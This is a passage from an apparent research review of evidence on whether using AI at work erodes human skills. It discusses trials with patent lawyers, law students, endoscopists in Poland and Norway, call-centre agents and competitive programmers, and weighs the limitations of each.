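All these experiments except the school study tested people within a single session. Research that follows professionals for months is rare, and technical AI researchers have mostly not studied deskilling. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on the topic.

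The best exception is a randomised trial with patent lawyers. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) describes the trial's design. Lawyers at firms that draft patents for Google either worked as usual or received a specialised AI tool, with training, for their everyday work. They completed drafting tasks at the start and again three months later, and raters who didn't know which group a lawyer belonged to scored the results.

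The newsletter *The Signal* reports results for 133 lawyers at 11 American firms. Even on a final task done without AI, the group that had used it scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the group that had worked as usual. That would put the average lawyer in the AI group ahead of about 63 per cent of the other group. Senior lawyers accounted for the advantage, with a gain of 0.45 standard deviations. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that junior lawyers had no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly. The researchers interpret this as a sign that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

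This trial is the strongest evidence against the idea that using AI at work generally weakens people's skills within months. However, Google employees helped run it, and the lawyers who got the tool also got training in applying AI to patent drafting, which might have taught them something about drafting. If the researchers kept to their planned two-to-one split, only about 44 lawyers worked without AI. The finding about juniors comes from only some of them, so it needs to be tested in a larger trial.

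A trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota also found no harm, over a much shorter period. The trial compared students who used AI from the beginning of a project with students who used it only for the final edit, according to Midwest Frontier AI. TaxProf Blog reports that early use didn't damage students' later understanding of the material, and Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a benefit that lasted after students stopped using AI. This is reassuring about starting a project with AI, but one project can't show how AI use affects a student's legal reasoning over a degree.

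### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The most widely discussed evidence of deskilling comes from a non-randomised study in Polish hospitals. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Each had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). Their hospitals introduced an AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, but the doctors had it only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after.

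*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured differences (odds ratio 0.69).

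Unlike the pupils and programmers, the doctors could already do this job well, so they had a skill to lose. But the patients changed along with the doctors' experience of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published criticisms that the two sets of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. The criticism about advanced growths is weaker than it sounds, because they are rarer, so a real fall would be harder to detect.

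Critics also objected that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If they hurried on days without AI, they may have been as capable as ever but looked less carefully. This fits the explanation Lenharo quotes from the researchers, who suggest that regular users of AI become less motivated and less focused when working without it. So even if the AI caused the fall, it may have reduced the doctors' effort rather than their skill.

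A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when the AI is taken away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This is simpler to measure than adenoma detection because it doesn't require a laboratory result.

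| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with over 1,000 past colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI. The less experienced doctors appeared to keep over half of their improvement, largely because the mix of doctors doing the procedures changed. Three doctors with below-average detection rates at the start did 44 per cent of the group's procedures in the first phase and only 12 per cent in the last. When the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the apparent gain almost disappeared (odds ratio 1.03). AI helped these doctors while they had it, but there is no good evidence that it improved or weakened their unaided skill.

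The experienced doctors' result doesn't strongly contradict the Polish one. Their odds ratio after losing the AI was 0.93, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At their starting rate, the lower end would mean a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. AI also hadn't improved their detection while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

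Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped, so any harm might fade once doctors go back to working alone. This fits with a temporary drop in effort or attention, but nobody has tested it directly. A hospital could do so by measuring unaided detection while doctors are using AI, then again one month and six months after they stop. It would also need a comparison group of similar doctors who never had the AI. The Norwegian trial had no such group, so its less experienced doctors could have been improving or declining for other reasons over its roughly two years.

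### Years of practice, with less control

Call centres provide better evidence that people can learn from an AI while using it. The Slow Panic, a newsletter, describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI that suggested replies. Productivity rose by about 15 per cent, and by much more among new and weaker agents. When the system went down, agents who had used it kept some of their improvement. Yao adds that they still handled chats faster than before they had it. Speed is a narrow measure of skill, and the outage result is for users of the tool in general, so it doesn't establish that the newest agents kept their larger gains. But if the AI had only been doing the work for them, the agents should have returned to their earlier speed during the outage.

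The suggestions may have worked as examples, because agents still had to read each one and decide whether to send it, and the next customer often had a similar problem. Yao offers a similar explanation for an older finding that chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. In that case the computer replaced the opponent, so the player still had to think.

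Yao's own study looked for both helpful and harmful use in the records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among ordinary users, those with stronger signs improved slightly less after ChatGPT's release. An increase of one standard deviation in these signs was associated with a gain about 18 rating points smaller, or 6 per cent of the average gain. Among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, there was no clear relationship between these signs and improvement.

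Yao suggests that the elite programmers used AI to support their practice while many others used it to avoid practising. That is plausible, but someone who solves most problems at the first attempt may be choosing easy ones, and would then improve slowly with or without AI. The signs of AI use didn't clearly increase with the release of either ChatGPT or the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, which makes it less certain that they measure AI use at all.

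The closest example of people losing an established skill over many years involves ordinary software. Lenharo describes a 2018 study, by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The longest randomised trial of AI described here lasted three months, which may be too short to detect such forgetting.
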